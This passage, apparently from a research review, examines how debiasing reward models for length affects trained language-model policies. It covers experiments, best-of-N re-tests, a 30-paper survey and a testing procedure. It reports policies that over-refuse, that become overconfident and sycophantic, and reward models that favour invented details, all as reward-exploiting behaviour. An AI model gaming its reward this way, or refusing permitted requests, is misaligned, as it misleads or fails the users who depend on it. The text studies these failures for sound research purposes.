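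| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the length bonus raises the quality of policy A's answers, because its longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers the quality of policy D's, because its longer answers tend to be better. But the test answers and both sets of scores are identical in all four cases, so every statistic computed from the test must be identical too. This includes preference accuracy, style-controlled accuracy, the correlation with length, and even statistics that use the true quality of every answer.

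In B and C, debiasing makes the policy less confident. The classification counts any change in another spurious cue as "substitution", including a fall, although the word suggests that the policy exploits the cue more. The proof also works with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, and confidence then rises by 0.5 in both rows. That version resembles the earlier example in which a length bonus partly offset the penalty for a hedge.

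The result is an existence proof, so it shows that a benchmark score can't guarantee success for every starting policy, but not how often a good score is misleading. The proof also requires the test answers to differ from those of the starting policy. If the test answers come from that policy and $\beta$ is known, one can estimate both optimized policies by giving each answer a weight of $e^{\beta r}$ or $e^{\beta r'}$, rescaled within each prompt. But under strong optimization most of the weight falls on a few answers, so the estimate becomes unreliable.

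The effect of a correction can also depend on which answers are used to estimate it. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that fell with length among short answers and rose with length among longer ones, then corrected it with a straight line. When they fitted the line to answers of average length, it sloped upward, so the correction subtracted a length bonus, and quality after optimization fell by 0.10. When they kept the same reward and starting policy but fitted the line to answers 1.5 standard deviations shorter, it sloped downward, so the correction encouraged length, and quality rose by 0.14.

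### What evaluation on policy outputs can settle

A second theorem in the paper shows that an evaluator can always tell the outcomes apart if they know the average true quality of both optimized policies' answers, the average amount of each cue in those answers, and which cues are spurious.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since the same quantities define the outcomes, and it is mainly useful as a list of what to measure. Some items on the list are hard to measure. Nobody can observe true quality for open-ended questions, so a study needs a stand-in such as factual accuracy or human votes. A cue missing from the list can change unnoticed. Averages can also hide a change, for example if a policy becomes more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones.

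Because measurements are noisy, Lamparth and colleagues suggest ignoring changes smaller than a margin based on the standard error, without correcting for the number of cues. With a 5% threshold and ten independent cues, an evaluator would see at least one apparent change about 40% of the time even if nothing had changed. Lamparth and colleagues accept the extra false alarms to miss fewer real cases of substitution.

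### A length penalty in policy training

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt, four in this case, and reinforces those that score better than the others. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of mostly open-ended requests. From each answer's score they subtracted a penalty proportional to its length:

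$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}.$$

Four policies were trained for 600 steps at each of three penalties, $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8. At $\lambda = 8$, an answer 50 tokens longer than another had to score 4 points higher to break even.

Each policy then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. The policy also stated the probability that each trivia answer was correct, and another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers. To measure sycophancy, the researchers questioned each policy's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct one.

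| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
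| Correct answers abandoned when questioned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

At the strongest penalty, the policy stated more confidence, gave fewer correct trivia answers, and was worse at indicating which answers were right. Training without the penalty produced none of these changes, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain them. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, in which the policy relies less on length and more on expressed confidence.

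Without the penalty, the policy's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 percentage points. At $\lambda = 8$, the gap was 43 points. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 additional points, and higher confidence for the other 4. The policy became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often and hardly adjusted the probabilities it stated.

The size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain. At $\lambda = 8$, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. With 1,000 questions for each of four policies, question sampling would account for only about 1.5 points either way. Most of the width must therefore come from differences between training runs, and four runs are too few to show what a typical run does.

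The strength of the penalty matters too. Training without the penalty lengthened answers by 12 tokens, perhaps because the researchers capped training answers at 256 tokens. At $\lambda = 4$, the average length was about the same as before training, and the declines in accuracy and calibration were not clearly significant. The harm was clear at $\lambda = 8$, when answers were 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about pushing a policy to be brief than about removing a reward for length.

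A direct penalty also differs from retraining a reward model because its size is fixed, and the researchers didn't estimate that size from the reward model's own reliance on length. This model only weakly preferred longer answers to the same prompt, with a correlation of 0.13 on one set of prompts. In the maths test by Fein and colleagues, it was less accurate when the correct answer was verbose. A reward model trained on ties or counterfactual pairs might make the policy much less averse to length than the penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens did.

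Shorter answers might also reduce accuracy directly. A policy that has learned to be brief may reason less before answering, which would hurt on TriviaQA but not on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. But trivia answers are short anyway, which weakens this explanation. To test it, the researchers would have needed a policy that learned to write equally short answers in another way. They also didn't count refusals, which the grader would presumably have marked wrong.

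The proposed mechanism is still plausible, since reward models already tend to penalise hedging and a length penalty further lowers the reward for it. But Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the reward model gave higher scores to confident wording in the trained policies' answers. They suggest regressing its scores on stated confidence within each prompt while holding length fixed.

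The policy could also have exploited other cues that the debiasing did not target. According to Lamparth and colleagues, an audit of the same reward model by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested 17 candidate features by rewriting answers without changing their length. The reward model favoured 10 features that a strong language-model judge disfavoured, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A policy that learned to invent details could become less factually accurate even without exploiting confidence.

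The experiment doesn't show whether people would like the penalised policies less. It uses trivia accuracy as the measure of true quality, although the training prompts were mostly open-ended requests. Crowdworkers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study also usually preferred the shorter of two answers. Losing 15 points of factual accuracy would be a serious problem in most uses, but comparing the policies' open-ended answers might have shown some benefit too.

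Earlier work suggests that a similar penalty can have a different side effect, excessive refusal. As Lamparth and colleagues describe it, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a fixed length penalty while training three policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4's preference for the penalised policies still declined late in training, and the policies became over-cautious and refused too much. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often policies refused with and without the penalty. Wang and colleagues' three-target reward model also came to prefer refusals, so refusals belong on the list of cues to track.

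### Shorter answers and sycophancy

In the Reddit data described earlier, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were shorter than the others. If the starting policy's answers show the same pattern, a length penalty would tend to favour endorsements, and sycophancy could rise.

The GRPO experiment found no clear change in how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when questioned, but this is a different behaviour from telling someone that they were right to quarrel with a friend. The rate rose by 2 points between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, and the reported intervals are wide enough to allow a rise of about 10. The policy was already abandoning 65% of its correct answers before training.

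### Length corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had used: the fitted length curve from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, at its default strength, and Fein and colleagues' method of removing a length direction from the model's internal state. Each corrected model picked the best of several answers to prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

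The table gives the average size of the correlation between reward and length, ignoring its sign, before and after fitting the curve.

| Reward model | All AlpacaEval answers together | Within AlpacaEval prompts | Within GSM8K prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.316 | 0.103 | 0.076 |
| With length curve | 0.037 | 0.116 | 0.096 |

The correction almost eliminated the overall correlation, but the correlations within prompts grew slightly. On AlpacaEval, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers to the same prompt, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On GSM8K, all five favoured longer answers after the correction, and the four newer ones had a stronger length preference than before.

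Removing the overall correlation between reward and length can introduce a length bias within prompts, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on length within any prompt. Simple questions get answers of about 100 words that score 1, and complex ones get answers of about 500 words that score 3. A line fitted to all the scores rises by 0.5 per 100 words. Subtracting it removes the overall correlation, but now a 550-word answer to a complex question scores 0.5 less than an equally good 450-word answer. Best-of-N sampling will favour the shorter one, although the original model scored them equally.

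If longer answers score lower overall, the same procedure creates a preference for length. This might explain the GSM8K results, since harder problems probably need longer solutions and get lower scores. Centring length and reward within each prompt before fitting the correction would avoid both errors.

The within-prompt correlations are small, which limits how much selecting for reward can change length. If reward and length are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.116, the highest-reward answer of 16 will differ from the average length by about 0.2 standard deviations. The effects on quality were also mixed. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts a language-model judge's choices for length, fell significantly with the curve for two reward models and rose for two others. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

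Removing the length direction reduced the average within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.103 to 0.035, and quality rose for four of the five reward models. Fein and colleagues estimate the direction from long and short answers to the same prompt. The comparison favours the second method because, in the re-test, the direction came from the same set of prompts as the evaluation. The lead researchers of the two papers also overlap, so they were comparing their own method with a rival's. An independent replication would be valuable.

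The re-test also seems to conflict with the rival method's original results. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* used corrected scores to label five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, then trained policies on the resulting preferences with DPO. Length-controlled win rates improved for all four combinations of policy and reward model. Different reward models, prompts and uses of the scores could explain the difference. Together, the two studies suggest that the correction sometimes helps a policy, but that developers can't tell when it will from a near-zero overall correlation.

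The re-test didn't track confidence, flattery or formatting. Where quality fell, it therefore can't show whether the cause was overcorrection or harmful substitution.

### How well benchmark accuracy predicts policy quality

The proof does not show how informative fixed-pair accuracy usually is. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, which Lamparth and colleagues call the most systematic test of this kind they know. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each one. They then treated each of the other reward models in turn as the true measure of quality and calculated how far the policy fell short.

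RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy quality under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. With a moderate penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the PPO correlation rose to 0.67. Adding more answers per prompt to the benchmark raised the correlation by only about 0.05. Accuracy is a useful guide, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of substantially different quality.

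These correlations probably overstate how well accuracy would predict the effect of debiasing. The ten reward models ranged widely in quality because some were trained on much noisier labels than others. A debiased model and its original often differ by a point or less, which makes them much harder to rank. Label noise also makes a reward model worse in general, while debiasing deliberately changes which answers it scores highly. Since the measures of true quality were also reward models, they may have shared some of the same biases.

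In an earlier experiment, reported in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter policy against four reward models. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average across their tests, while one that scored 73.6 produced the best. This is only tentative evidence that the benchmark can misrank reward models, because the policy averages differed by only 1.2 points, each came from a single run, and the larger reward models used a different training setting.

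A policy can also improve when the reward model's accuracy barely changes. In a 2023 study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model to respond more consistently to small changes in the instructions, which altered its preference accuracy by at most one point. Human raters found the resulting policy useful 57.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the original. This is again a single run, but it suggests that a developer who selects reward models on accuracy alone could discard a useful correction.

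### What 30 published studies measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference learning. None showed both that the quality of an optimized policy improved and that other spurious cues from a stated list didn't change. The review required both to count a paper as demonstrating success.

Twelve papers reported better policies but didn't report results for the untargeted cues, so the policies could have succeeded with or without substitution. The researchers also consider harmful substitution possible, presumably because the quality measures may share the reward model's biases. Thirteen papers didn't measure whether the debiased reward model improved a policy.

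For each of the other five, at least one reported setting made a policy worse. They include Singhal and colleagues and Bu and colleagues, whose length-balanced data produced a weaker policy than ordinary training, and Park and colleagues (2024), who penalise length in DPO. For the last two, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* and Fein and colleagues, the evidence of a decline comes from the best-of-N re-test. For Fein and colleagues, four of the five reward models still gave better results than before.

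The survey shows that evidence is missing, not that the methods failed. Its standard is demanding, and many of the papers predate it. The specific gap it identifies is that none of the papers measured the confidence of the optimized policy's answers. Popular policy evaluations such as AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena don't fill this gap, because they estimate quality without reporting changes in the untargeted cues.

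### A test procedure

A developer can test a debiased reward model with a modest number of policy outputs before committing to a full training run.

1. **Use at least two starting policies.** They should come from different model families, because the correlation between length and quality can differ from one policy to another. The RewardBench 2 study also found that high benchmark scores may fail to carry over to PPO when the reward model and the policy have different origins. Results for each policy should be reported separately, because an average could hide a success and a failure.

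2. **Begin with best-of-N, then train briefly.** The original and debiased reward models can choose from the same sampled answers, which makes the comparison paired and inexpensive. If the two choices differ in correctness on 10% of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about one point. Best-of-N can't find behaviour that the starting policy never shows, so a short training run with several seeds should follow.

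3. **Check the spread of the scores.** In the three-feature example, removing length reduces the standard deviation of the test scores from 1.73 to 1.41, a change that matters for training but not for best-of-N. Rescaling the debiased scores to the original spread helps separate the effect of the missing cue from that of weaker optimization.

4. **Track several cues in the chosen and generated answers.** Length, formatting, hedging, stated confidence, agreement with the user and refusals are a reasonable minimum. A claim of no substitution should name the cues it covers and give an uncertainty interval for each, since a noisy measurement can hide a real change.

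5. **Measure quality independently of the reward model.** Questions with checkable answers can reveal a loss of accuracy like the one on TriviaQA, and blind human votes can cover open-ended requests. A language-model judge is less suitable if it follows the same criteria as the reward model, because it may reward the same mistakes.

6. **Repeat the comparison at several strengths.** Zero, a quarter, half, three quarters and full correction would be enough to show the shape of the curve. If quality rises at first and then falls, full correction is too strong and a partial one may work. If quality falls from the start, removing the cue is costly for that policy. The cue may carry real information about quality, or it may only be correlated with quality in that policy's answers, as with policy D. Rewriting some answers to change only the cue, and asking people to compare the versions, can help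 distinguish the two.
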